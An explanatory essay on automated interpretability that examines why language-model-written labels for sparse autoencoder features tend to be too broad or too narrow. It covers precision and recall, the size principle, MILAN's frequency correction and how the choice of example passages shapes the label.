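# Generic and specific labels in automated feature interpretation, and what causes the difference

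## What a feature label is and how its breadth is measured

Automated interpretability is the practice of using one language model to describe in words what the internal parts of another respond to. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers that nobody designed to have particular meanings. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles news about interest rates, for example, has to find a part whose numbers rise when the model processes such news, and then name it. Large models have millions of candidate parts, too many for people to name by hand, so a second model names them.

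Automatically generated feature labels tend to be too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) calls automatic explanations "overly broad", and people have made this complaint since the method began. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, and its contributions note credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad. Some labels are too narrow instead. Distinguishing the two errors and measuring them requires some knowledge of how labels are produced.

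### Features and sparse autoencoders

A neuron, a single unit of the network, is usually a poor choice for labeling because it often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

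A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the list of numbers *h* that the model holds at one token (a word or a piece of a word) and learns to rebuild it as a sum:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *a* is an activation, which measures how much of that direction is present at the token. Training pushes nearly all the activations to zero at any given token, and the dictionary of directions has many more entries than *h* has dimensions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, labelled dictionaries of between about 16,000 and 262,000 entries, of which a few dozen were typically active at once. Each entry is called a feature, and the hope is that it stands for one recognisable property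 of the text.

### From activations to a label

Paulo and colleagues first ran the model over ten million tokens of web text and recorded where and how strongly each feature was active. For each feature, they then picked 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it was active, called exemplars. An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, read the exemplars, with the activating tokens between double angle brackets and the activation strengths after each passage, and wrote a short description. This description is the label, which some papers call an explanation or an interpretation. Finally, a scorer model used the label, without seeing the exemplars, to predict where the feature was active. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling a million features this way costs $200, which helps explain why the approach caught on.

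Other groups keep the four steps but change the settings. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer model reads up to ten of the strongest passages plus five from each quarter of the range of activation strengths. Two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, each write labels and grade the other's. The scorer model's inactive passages include both random ones and hard negatives, which resemble the active passages. In this paper, the hard negatives are passages that activate a different feature with a similar direction. Each of these settings affects how broad the label is.

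### Detection and fuzzing

Two common ways of grading a label both come from EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline. In one of them, detection scoring, the scorer model reads the label and a handful of passages, some of which activate the feature, and marks each whole passage 1 (active) or 0 (inactive). The detection score is the share of correct answers. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active passages per feature, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 100 inactive ones, with five passages in each prompt. Guessing gives an expected score of 0.5, and labels they assigned to features at random had a median score of 0.51. EleutherAI's first version, from July 2024, used 50 active and 20 inactive passages and corrected for the imbalance.

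One of the worked examples in the detection prompt has a label about positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position". The answer key accepts a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and rejects one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. But it also accepts a passage about tackles and a guard while rejecting one about a defensive end, and it is hard to find a reading of the label that fits both answers. Whether a passage fits a label is a matter of judgement, so any score based on such judgements is somewhat imprecise.

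Fuzzing scoring tests a label at the level of individual tokens. The scorer model is given the label and passages with some tokens in brackets, and it predicts whether the bracketed tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In EleutherAI's first version, every passage activated the feature. In five of every seven passages, the brackets marked the tokens that activated it, and in the other two they marked randomly chosen tokens. The fuzzing score is again the share of correct answers.

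The two scores can differ sharply, and the difference helps show how broad a label is. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B with the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", to which the explainer model had added a remark about formal tone. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The feature is active on phrases like "This is needed because". In fuzzing, "is needed" was in brackets, so the scorer model could easily match the words to the label. In detection, there were no brackets, and the scorer had to decide which passages contained linking verbs in the relevant sense. The label was little help there because most English prose contains linking verbs, and the label was specific about the tokens but vague about their context.

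### The label as a classifier

Detection scoring treats a label as a classifier that sorts passages into those that fit it and those that do not. Two numbers describe how well this sorting matches the feature's own.

Precision = (active passages that fit the label) ÷ (all passages that fit the label)

Recall = (active passages that fit the label) ÷ (all active passages)

A label that is too broad has low precision because it fits many passages on which the feature is inactive, and one that is too narrow has low recall because it misses many passages on which the feature is active. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". For this feature, the label "the word *stop*" has high recall but low precision, while "*stop* after *don't*" has high precision but low recall.

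*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) makes the same point with six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron in the example is active on the dogs and the cat. The label "pet" has a precision and recall of 1. "Animal" also has a recall of 1, but its precision is 0.5, while "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. Both measures are needed to distinguish "pet" from the other two labels, because "animal" has the same recall and "dog" has the same precision.

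With pictures of six animals the differences look mild. Real features are active on a tiny share of text, and there an error in breadth can be enormous. Take an invented example. Out of 10,000 passages, 20 activate a certain feature. Three candidate labels fit different numbers of passages:

| Label (invented example) | Passages that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
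| "Financial terms" | 400 | 20 | 5% | 100% | 0.10 |
| "Central-bank decisions on interest rates" | 22 | 19 | 86% | 95% | 0.90 |
| "Federal Reserve rate rises" | 8 | 8 | 100% | 40% | 0.57 |

"Financial terms" fits all 20 passages that activate the feature, so it can look right to anyone who reads only those passages, but it also fits 380 others. "Central-bank decisions on interest rates" fits 19 of the 20, along with three passages that don't activate the feature. "Federal Reserve rate rises" fits only passages that activate the feature, but it misses 12 of the 20, perhaps because they concern the Bank of England or a rate cut.

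The last column gives F1, the harmonic mean of the two measures, which is low if either of them is low. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of grading a label. They took correct labels and either removed half of the inputs each one covered or doubled the number by adding random inputs. F1 was one of only five measures that reliably fell in both cases. Several popular measures barely changed when the label became too broad, so a scoring rule can favour broad labels.

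Dividing recall by precision gives the size of the label relative to the feature. "Financial terms" covers 20 times as many passages as the feature does (400 against 20), the central-bank label 1.1 times as many, and the Federal Reserve label 0.4 times. This ratio does not measure whether the label covers the right passages. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes features by patterns of tokens instead of prose, and reports two cases. One description had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it was clearly too narrow. The other had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, so it was nearly the right size but covered mostly the wrong text.

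A label can also be too broad and too narrow at once, and this seems to be common among neuron labels. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the GPT-4 labels from the 2023 project, all from the small group that GPT-4 itself had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. They had another model write sentences containing things each label covers, and checked whether the neuron was active on them. Then they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered it. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. It was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

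The 0.64 is not comparable with the 86% in the invented example, because it was measured largely on sentences that a model wrote to fit the label. Precision depends on the mix of text tested, and passages from a corpus give a different mix. Still, these were the best-scoring labels at the time, and Huang and colleagues judged it risky to rely on them for any further task.

### Three kinds of "generic" label

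Critics call a label generic in three different situations: when it names a clear category that is too wide, when it is an empty phrase, and when it is wide but accurate.

In the invented example, "financial terms" is a clear category that is too wide. Two readers would mostly agree on which passages fit it. Its predictions are definite but wrong on 380 passages, and a test that includes some of those passages will show the error.

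An empty phrase predicts hardly anything. One label that Paulo and colleagues print for an ordinary sentence begins "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects" and goes on to mention identity, community and competition. It scored 0.70 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, and the fuzzing score is not far above chance. A reader could not use the label to pick out passages, because it is unclear what it would exclude. In the invented corpus, a label like "various nouns" would fit practically all 10,000 passages, so its precision would be 0.2%, the share of passages that activate the feature. The grading instructions in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) give a middling mark to a label that is "useful but moderately broad" and the lowest mark to one that is "unusably broad" or a grab bag. They also warn against filler such as "things", "terms" and "important words". By that standard, "terms"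 is filler in the label "financial terms", but "financial" narrows the range of passages the label fits.

Then there is the wide label that is correct because the feature is wide. Suppose the feature in the invented example were active on all 400 financial passages and on nothing else. "Financial terms" would then have a precision and a recall of 100%, and replacing it with something more specific would make it worse. Some features are in fact like this. Feldhus and Kopf list financial terms among the ordinary high-level categories that a model may have learned, alongside legal terminology and the names of capital cities. A label from Paulo and colleagues that covers pronouns of every person, singular and plural, takes in a huge amount of text and still scored 0.90 on detection. (Its 0.70 on fuzzing leaves some doubt whether the feature is quite that wide.)

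A label's wording alone doesn't show how broad the feature is. The label "financial terms" could describe a feature active on 20 passages or one active on 400, and the active passages would fit the label in both cases. The two cases differ in how much financial text leaves the feature inactive.

### What goes wrong when the breadth is wrong

Most people first encounter a feature by searching for a phrase and looking through the labels that come up. Someone looking for the feature on interest-rate decisions will probably not find it if it is labeled "financial terms", and if they do, it may be one of many features with that label.

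*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measures how often features share a label in a public collection of 722 features from two models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 distinct labels. The label "plural nouns" belonged to 101 features, and 82.1% of all features shared their label with at least one other. On average, reading the label still left about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features. Notes in the collection suggest that one of the 101 "plural nouns" features is active in algebra, another in scientific writing, and another in several languages, differences that a longer label could have recorded.

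The count comes from labels written by people, not a model. McCann expects automatic labels to be shared between features more often but did not measure this. The 101 features also come from 18 different places across the two models, and some may well represent the same property at successive stages of processing, in which case sharing a label is not a mistake. McCann's point that a label can be true of a feature without identifying it still holds. Precision and recall on passages do not detect this problem because they compare a label with one feature at a time.

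A label of the wrong breadth does more harm in an audit than in a search, because an auditor takes the labels of active features as evidence of what the model is representing, and the labels of inactive features as evidence of what it is not. In the invented example, the feature is inactive on 380 financial passages. If it were labeled "financial terms", the auditor might conclude that the model had failed to represent the subject of those passages. If it were labeled "Federal Reserve rate rises", the auditor would report that the model was representing Federal Reserve rate rises on all 20 passages where the feature is active, although 12 of them are about something else.

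## Why an explainer model tends to write a category name

Suppose an explainer model is given ten exemplars of the feature in the invented example, all about central banks setting interest rates. The label "central-bank decisions on interest rates" fits all ten, but so do "financial terms", "economics" and "English prose". A passage that fits a narrow label also fits any wider label that includes it, so no exemplar can be evidence against the wider label. Only a financial passage on which the feature is inactive could provide that evidence. The invented corpus has 380 such passages, but none of them are in the explainer model's input if it is given only exemplars, so the most direct fix is to add a contrast set.

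Exemplars can, however, count against a narrow label. One of the 20 active passages does not fit the central-bank label, and a random draw of ten from the 20 includes that passage half the time. When the draw includes it, an explainer model whose label must fit every exemplar has to replace the central-bank label with a broader one. Exemplars never force the model to choose a narrower label.

### The size principle

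Even so, people often learn narrow meanings from positive examples. A child can work out roughly which animals are dogs without anyone listing the animals that aren't. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) proposes that a learner has a set of candidate meanings for a word and gives each one a prior probability, which is how plausible that meaning was before the learner saw any examples. The learner then multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the probability of seeing these particular examples if that meaning were correct.

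The likelihood favours narrow meanings. If the examples are random draws from the things a word covers, and the word covers *K* things, each of those things has a probability of 1/*K* of coming up on any draw. For *n* examples, this gives:

Likelihood = (1/*K*)ⁿ if the meaning fits all the examples, and 0 if it doesn't

Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Applied to labels, *K* is the number of passages that fit the label: 400 for "financial terms" and 22 for "central-bank decisions on interest rates". With ten exemplars that fit both, the likelihood of the central-bank label is higher by a factor of:

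(400 ÷ 22)¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹²

That is four trillion to one, although both labels are true of every exemplar. If the feature were active on financial text in general, ten random exemplars should include some about mortgages or share prices. It would be what Xu and Tenenbaum call a suspicious coincidence for all ten to be about central banks.

The formula makes two simplifications. It allows the same passage to appear twice, whereas exemplars are normally all different, and without repeats the ratio rises to about 4 × 10¹³. It also gives zero likelihood to any label that misses a single exemplar, which is too strict for real features. If we instead allow for one exemplar in twenty being a stray from elsewhere in the corpus, a single mismatch no longer rules a label out. When nine exemplars fit the central-bank label and the tenth is some other financial passage, the evidence still favors that label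 over "financial terms" by about 460 million to one.

This argument depends on treating the exemplars as random draws from whatever the label covers. If a learner instead assumes that somebody picked the passages for an unrelated reason and they happen to fit, every label that fits has a likelihood of 1. The ratio between any two of these labels is then also 1, and further exemplars that fit both don't change it. Likewise, an explainer model that only checks whether a label fits can only use its prior to choose between "financial terms" and the central-bank label.

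Suppose that the prior favours "financial terms" by 40 to 1. The two ways of reasoning soon part company:

| Exemplars read (all fit both labels) | Only checking that the label fits | Following the size principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 1 for "financial terms" | 40 to 1 for "financial terms" |
| 1 | 40 to 1 for "financial terms" | 2 to 1 for "financial terms" |
| 2 | 40 to 1 for "financial terms" | 8 to 1 for the central-bank label |
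| 10 | 40 to 1 for "financial terms" | 100 billion to 1 for the central-bank label |

People behave more like the right-hand column, at least in Xu and Tenenbaum's first experiment. They asked 22 students to help a puppet who spoke a foreign language pick out objects. In some trials, the students saw one example of a new word, such as a Dalmatian called a "fep", and in others they saw three. Across trials with dogs, peppers and trucks, students who had seen one example accepted 76% of the test pictures from the same everyday category (other dogs, in the Dalmatian trials) and 9% of those from the wider category (other animals). After three examples of the same narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, they accepted only 16% of the pictures from the everyday category, even though the two extra examples had not ruled out any meaning that was possible before.

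The trials with one example also show the effect of the prior. One Dalmatian is equally consistent with "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal", but most people chose "dog". Psychologists call categories of this intermediate size basic-level categories, and adults seem to default to them when they have little evidence. An explainer model that ignored the size principle would presumably also default to a familiar category, however many exemplars it read.

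People don't apply the principle reliably either. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed it more often when he made it explicit that the examples were random draws from the category, but still not consistently.

### Evidence from language models

Most of the evidence on whether language models follow the size principle comes from the number game. The player sees a few numbers produced by an unknown program and judges which other numbers it is likely to produce. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 2 and 8, which could come from a program for even numbers or one for powers of two. There are 50 even numbers between 1 and 100 but only six powers of two, excluding 1, so the size principle favours powers of two by (50 ÷ 6)², or about 69 to 1.

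*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) compared language models with a large set of human answers to the number game and added a new version of the task that uses prominent cities. In at least one set-up, it found no evidence that the models were sensitive to suspicious coincidences, with either numbers or cities.

*CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of human and machine thinking, includes an example with newer models. Given 15, 39 and 35, only two of 11 people (18%) thought that 41 was likely to come next. Every run of every model accepted 41, always on the grounds that it was odd like the others. People seemed to hedge between "odd numbers" and "numbers in the teens and thirties", while the models committed to the first compact rule that fitted. Like "financial terms", "odd numbers" is a short, familiar category that fits every example but also covers much else.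 However, the human sample is small, and the item comes from a set chosen for severe disagreement between people and three strong models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2). *CogGym* presents it as an illustration, not as typical.

The number game is also very different from feature labeling, and there is some evidence that explainer models respond to how narrow the exemplars are. Paulo and colleagues found that their explainer model often wrote more specific labels when it saw only the passages that activated the feature most. Those passages were no better than other exemplars at ruling out a broader label, so the model was doing more than checking for fit. A reasonable reading is that explainer models give some weight to the coincidence of seeing only narrow exemplars, but much less than the size principle would. Neither the number-game results nor Paulo and colleagues' experiments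 measure how much weight they give it.

### Common phrases and how MILAN corrected for them

An explainer model has a prior over phrases as well as meanings. It builds labels from likely sequences of words, and "financial terms" is a likelier phrase than "central-bank decisions on interest rates" before the model is given any exemplars. Phrases that suit many features also appear often in people's descriptions of features, so a model trained on such descriptions learns to give these phrases a higher probability.

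Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, worked out a correction for this while labelling neurons in vision models. Their method, MILAN, predates the use of general-purpose chat models as explainers. It uses two probabilities. One is *p*(*d*|*E*), the probability that a person would describe the exemplars *E* with the description *d*. The other is *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would use *d* for any neuron at all. An ordinary captioning system picks the description with the highest *p*(*d*|*E*). MILAN, in its basic form, picks the one with the highest value of:

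log *p*(*d*|*E*) − log *p*(*d*)

This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. It measures how much more likely a description becomes once the exemplars are known. With invented probabilities for the two labels, the correction reverses their order:

| Label (invented example) | *p*(*d*\|*E*) | *p*(*d*) | First ÷ second | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Financial terms" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 2.7 |
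| "Central-bank decisions on interest rates" | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 100 | 4.6 |

Given the exemplars, "financial terms" is six times as likely as the central-bank label, so a captioning system would choose it. But without the exemplars, it was already 40 times as likely. The exemplars made "financial terms" 15 times likelier and the central-bank label 100 times likelier. Pointwise mutual information measures this increase, so it is higher for the central-bank label.

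Choosing the description with the highest pointwise mutual information is closely related to the size principle. By Bayes' rule, *p*(*d*|*E*) divided by *p*(*d*) equals *p*(*E*|*d*) divided by *p*(*E*). Since *p*(*E*) is the same for every description, the chosen description is the one that makes the exemplars most probable, regardless of its prior. If the exemplars are random draws from what the description covers, that is the description with the smallest extension that still fits them.

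Taken to its limit, this would be a mistake. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who gave every possible set of objects the same prior would always conclude that a word covers exactly the examples seen so far and nothing else. The label would be as narrow as possible and useless for predicting anything new. Hernandez and colleagues ran into a more mundane problem, which was that subtracting log *p*(*d*) penalises common words like "the" and produces clumsy English. They therefore subtracted only a fraction λ of it:

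log *p*(*d*|*E*) − λ log *p*(*d*)

λ was 0.2 in all the paper's experiments, which makes the correction quite mild. In the invented example, a phrase that is 40 times as common as its rival loses only a factor of 40 to the power 0.2, or about 2.1. "Financial terms" starts with a sixfold lead, so it still ranks above the central-bank label. That order would reverse only if λ were above about 0.49.

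Hernandez and colleagues estimated the two probabilities from descriptions of 20,000 neurons in seven vision models. For each neuron, they took the 15 images that activated it most, marked the regions where it was active, and asked three people what the regions had in common. They trained a captioning model on the images and descriptions to estimate *p*(*d*|*E*), and a small language model on the descriptions alone to estimate *p*(*d*). For a new neuron, MILAN uses the captioning model to find 50 likely descriptions and then reranks them with the corrected formula, so it can choose a specific description only if that description is among the 50.

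Hernandez and colleagues tested the correction on four networks whose neurons they had left out of the training data. They measured how closely MILAN's descriptions matched people's using BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts word by word. With the correction, MILAN scored higher than ordinary captioning on three networks (0.38 against 0.34, 0.37 against 0.31, and 0.35 against 0.27) and about the same on the fourth (0.31 against 0.30).

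These scores measure agreement with people, and people's descriptions can be broad too. *MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to MILAN, reports that the descriptions in the part of the dataset it used average only four or five words. Apart from words like "and" and "of", the most common words include "objects", "items" and "people". A system could agree well with such descriptions and still write labels that are too broad. The "plural nouns" labels that McCann counted also came from people, so vague category names aren't unique to language models.

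MILAN also wrote some vague labels despite the correction. Where a person had written "sea life", it wrote "Similar color patterns". Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to a concept missing from the training data. If so, the 50 candidates probably didn't include a good label for the correction to promote. Other labels were too specific. For a neuron that a person had described as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects, MILAN wrote "Noodle dishes".

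Paulo and colleagues' pipeline has no such correction. The explainer model writes one label, and the pipeline keeps it even if it is a common phrase. This probably makes labels broader, but the MILAN results can't show how much, because they come from a much smaller kind of model trained on image captions.

### The explainer's instructions

The wording of an explainer model's prompt may also encourage category names. Paulo and colleagues, who print their prompt in full, tell the explainer model to write an interpretation that "thoroughly encapsulates possible patterns" in the text and to describe what the examples have in common. Both instructions favour recall, because a label that covers all the exemplars satisfies them. They give no instruction about precision, so a label that also fits half the rest of the corpus would still comply. Nor do they tell the explainer model how they selected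 the passages. Fernbach's results suggest that such information affects how narrowly people generalise, and it might affect a language model too.

The prompt includes two requests for a concise answer. Since the qualifications that narrow a label usually take extra words, the model could leave them out to be brief. "Financial terms" is shorter than "central-bank decisions on interest rates". McCann notes that automated pipelines typically produce brief noun phrases, and that there are far fewer of these than features in a large dictionary, so some features must share a label. But shorter labels aren't always broader. "Federal Reserve rate rises" is both shorter and narrower than the central-bank label, while the label beginning "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects" has 17 words and excludes almost nothing.

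Paulo and colleagues also forbid lists of possible interpretations. This rules out only competing guesses, but an explainer model that took it as a ban on all lists couldn't name both topics for a feature that is active on rate decisions and bond auctions. It would have to use a heading that covers both, such as "financial terms". In practice, though, the explainer model often put lists in its labels.

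The explainer model is also instructed to summarise patterns instead of giving examples of important tokens. For some features, though, the pattern consists of specific tokens. One EleutherAI feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and a summary like "negated verbs" would be much too broad for it. The explainer model did not always follow this instruction. Its label for a feature active on adjectives describing a person's expertise also lists "experienced", "skilled", "knowledgeable" and "qualified". That label scored 0.88 on detection and 0.83 on fuzzing.

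At least one instruction should help keep labels narrow. It lets the explainer model leave uninformative examples out of its description, so the model doesn't have to widen a good label to fit one stray passage.

The prompt also contains a worked example, which may influence the form of the labels as much as any instruction. Its passages contain "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and its sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment", a category name with a remark about tone. The label for linking verbs that did so badly on detection has the same structure. Language models often copy the form of the examples in their prompts, although the resemblance here could be a coincidence.

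*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) aims to replace existing labels with more precise ones. The explainer model still has to summarize the common attribute, but it also has to write a sentence expanding on the label and then a longer explanation that is sufficient on its own. These longer texts can include details that don't fit into the short label. However, the explainer model sees ten inactive documents beside the ten active ones, so any gain in precision could come from those documents rather than the prompt's wording. The filtering prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* discourages one kind of broad label with an instruction to the grader not to reward an explanation that describes only the topic of the whole sentence.

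All these effects of wording are inferences from reading the prompts. Paulo and colleagues did not vary the wording of the instructions or the demand for brevity. They did vary the explainer model and try two changes to the prompt's contents. The table gives the median scores.

| Who wrote the label, and how | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, standard prompt | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without activation strengths | 0.75 | 0.73 |
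| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning step by step first | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A person (100 features only) | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Step-by-step reasoning did not raise the median scores, although the appendix describes the scores as slightly higher with this method. On a third test, which compares the label with passages by their similarity in meaning, the median fell from 0.68 to 0.65. The explainer model could have noticed a narrower pattern with this method, because it had to list some of the marked words and then note what the surrounding text had in common before writing a label.

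The number of exemplars also made little difference. Median scores were 0.73 on fuzzing and 0.71 on detection with 10 exemplars, 0.76 and 0.74 with 40, and no better with 60. This doesn't settle whether the explainer model follows the size principle, because a learner that did would already find ten exemplars overwhelming evidence.

As explainers, Llama 3.1 70B did better than the 8B version, but neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor a person did better than Llama 3.1 70B on these two tests. Paulo and colleagues add that Claude's labels might have been better with a prompt tuned to that model, since they had developed their prompt with Llama. The tests score how well a label predicts activity, and they did not report separately whether the stronger models wrote narrower labels. The models date from 2024.

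## How the choice of example passages changes the label

A feature may be active on thousands of passages, but the explainer model reads a few dozen at most. Which ones it reads can decide whether the label comes out narrow or broad. Researchers usually rank the active passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and then choose exemplars by one of three rules:

- Top sampling takes the passages with the strongest activations.
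- Random sampling gives every active passage the same chance.
- Stratified sampling divides the ranked passages into groups of equal size, such as tenths (deciles), and draws the same number from each.

All three rules are in use. Early projects favoured top sampling. According to *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), Bills and colleagues used the five strongest passages for each neuron, and Choi and colleagues (2024) used between 10 and 20. *ScopeSAE* (2026) still gives GPT-4o only the strongest passages, but *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a sample from across the feature's range of activations as typical. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines top and stratified sampling, and about half of a full set of 30 passages comes from the strongest quarter.

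### Similar passages and mixed passages

Suppose that, of the 20 passages in the invented example, the eight about Federal Reserve rate rises activate the feature most strongly. The 11 about other central-bank decisions activate it less, and the one about a bond auction activates it least.

With top sampling, all eight exemplars given to the explainer model are about Federal Reserve rate rises. The central-bank label fits them too, but a model that gives any weight to coincidence will tend to choose "Federal Reserve rate rises", which is too narrow. The size principle favours this label by about 320,000 to one, because there are about 320,000 ways to choose eight passages from the 22 that fit the central-bank label and only one way to choose eight from the eight that fit the Federal Reserve label. This conclusion is wrong because the principle assumes that the passages were drawn at random,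 and the top eight were not. Top sampling can therefore mislead a model that reasons well about coincidences more than one that only checks whether a label fits, unless the prompt explains how the researchers chose the passages.

Only eight passages are about Federal Reserve rate rises, so a random draw of ten must include at least two that are not, and the narrow label no longer fits them all. The narrowest label that does is "central-bank decisions on interest rates", or something as wide as "financial terms" if the draw includes the bond auction. If the passages have no subject in common, a label that covers them all may describe only their grammar.

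Stratified sampling has much the same effect. Drawing one passage from each tenth still gives the bond auction a 50% chance of inclusion, because the weakest tenth contains only that passage and one other. But stratified sampling always includes one of the two, whereas a random draw of ten misses both 24% of the time. With 40 exemplars and a common feature, this difference nearly disappears, because a random draw misses any given tenth only about 1.5% of the time. If a feature is so rare that only 40 passages activate it, all three rules select the same 40.

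Similar passages don't guarantee a narrow label, though. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but has the label "belt". Passages containing that expression share the whole idiom, but the label mentions only the noun. It is too broad to help with writing new text that activates the feature, because most text about belts doesn't contain the idiom.

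### What happened when Paulo and colleagues changed the rule

Paulo and colleagues compared the three rules on more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B, using their usual 40 exemplars per label and 200 test passages. The feature was active in half of the test passages, and these were spread evenly over the deciles. The table gives the median scores, with the test of similarity in meaning in the last column.

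| Exemplars | Fuzzing | Detection | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

As expected, random and stratified sampling gave almost the same results. Top sampling did slightly worse on fuzzing and detection, but the scores overlapped heavily. On fuzzing, the middle half of the features scored 0.64 to 0.83 with top sampling and 0.69 to 0.87 with stratified sampling.

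The medians do not show two larger, opposing effects. Labels from the strongest passages had higher specificity, so the scorer model wrongly accepted fewer inactive passages. They also had lower sensitivity (recall), so it missed more active ones. The misses were concentrated among weak activations. Accuracy fell from the strongest decile to the weakest under every rule, but it fell fastest for labels from top sampling. The Federal Reserve label would produce this pattern, since it fits the eight strongest passages and none of the rest.

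Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest passages would have missed this effect. The scoring in *ScopeSAE* has that limitation because GPT-4o reads a feature's strongest passages and returns both a description and a score. The score therefore can't reflect weaker activations that the description leaves out.

The test penalized narrow labels more than broad ones. Half of its passages were active, and a label lost points for each one it missed. The inactive passages came from random text, which seldom fits even a fairly broad label. The small advantage of mixed samples on fuzzing and detection might therefore shrink or reverse if the inactive passages were harder to tell apart from the active ones.

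Top sampling came first on the similarity test. Paulo and colleagues don't explain the reversal. It happened possibly because labels from the strongest passages name concrete subject matter, which a model can match to a passage more easily than a general description of its grammar.

### Two features with opposite results

Paulo and colleagues also publish labels from both kinds of sample for two features. The wider label was better for one feature and useless for the other.

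| Feature | Exemplars | Gist of the label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Strongest only | A buffer that separates or protects things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" | Whole range | Separation, plus "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest only | Food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Words near prepositions and articles | 0.57 | 0.54 |

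The explainer model wrote a definition as its label for the first feature when it was given the feature's strongest passages. The label begins "The concept of a buffer", defines a buffer as something that separates, shields or protects one thing from another, and lists physical barriers, chemical reactions and data processing as typical contexts. The passages evidently covered several subjects, but all of them used the word "buffer".

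The sample from the whole range led to a less elegant label. It first lists words for separation in space or time, such as "buffers, zones, or cushions", and then some colloquial words, "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", described as a television show or an enthusiast. The colloquial words are unrelated in meaning to "buffer", so the feature probably responds to the spelling, with stronger activations when the word is "buffer". If so, a label such as "words beginning with *buff*" might be better than either label, as it would be shorter and more exact.

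If the scorer model rejected all 100 inactive passages, the first label's detection score of 0.74 means that the model recognised only 48 of the 100 active ones. On the same assumption, it recognised 86 with the wider label.

Whether the narrow label counts as a failure depends partly on how much weak activations matter. Detection scoring gives a barely active passage the same weight as the strongest one. A researcher who regards weak activations as noise could accept a label that doesn't cover them, but that would be hard to defend for this feature because the passages outside the narrow label follow their own clear pattern.

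For the second feature, the strongest passages gave the better label. The label covers food and events involving food, with leftovers as a frequent topic. It also includes eating, serving and storing food, the amount of food, and the pleasure people take in it. This label is specific enough for a reader to sort passages with, but it isn't especially narrow. If the feature is about leftovers, "descriptions of food" is too broad, and random inactive passages would include too few about food to show that.

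The explainer model's label for the mixed sample describes the marked tokens as often coming before or after "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", and as frequently indicating a relationship between objects or actions. The second description is uninformative because it fits nearly every English sentence. The label's scores were close to chance.

The scores suggest that the mixed sample contained enough about food to support the food label. To reach 0.89 on detection, the scorer model must have recognised at least 78 of the 100 active passages as fitting that label. If Paulo and colleagues tested this pair in their usual way, the 100 passages came from all ten deciles, so a random sample of 40 should have contained about 31 that fit. The explainer model could have written the food label, since its prompt allowed it to leave out the passages that didn't fit.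 Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wider sample confused the model and that the pattern was clearer in the most strongly activating passages. A mixed sample can therefore broaden a label either by showing that the feature really is wide or by obscuring a pattern that most of the passages share.

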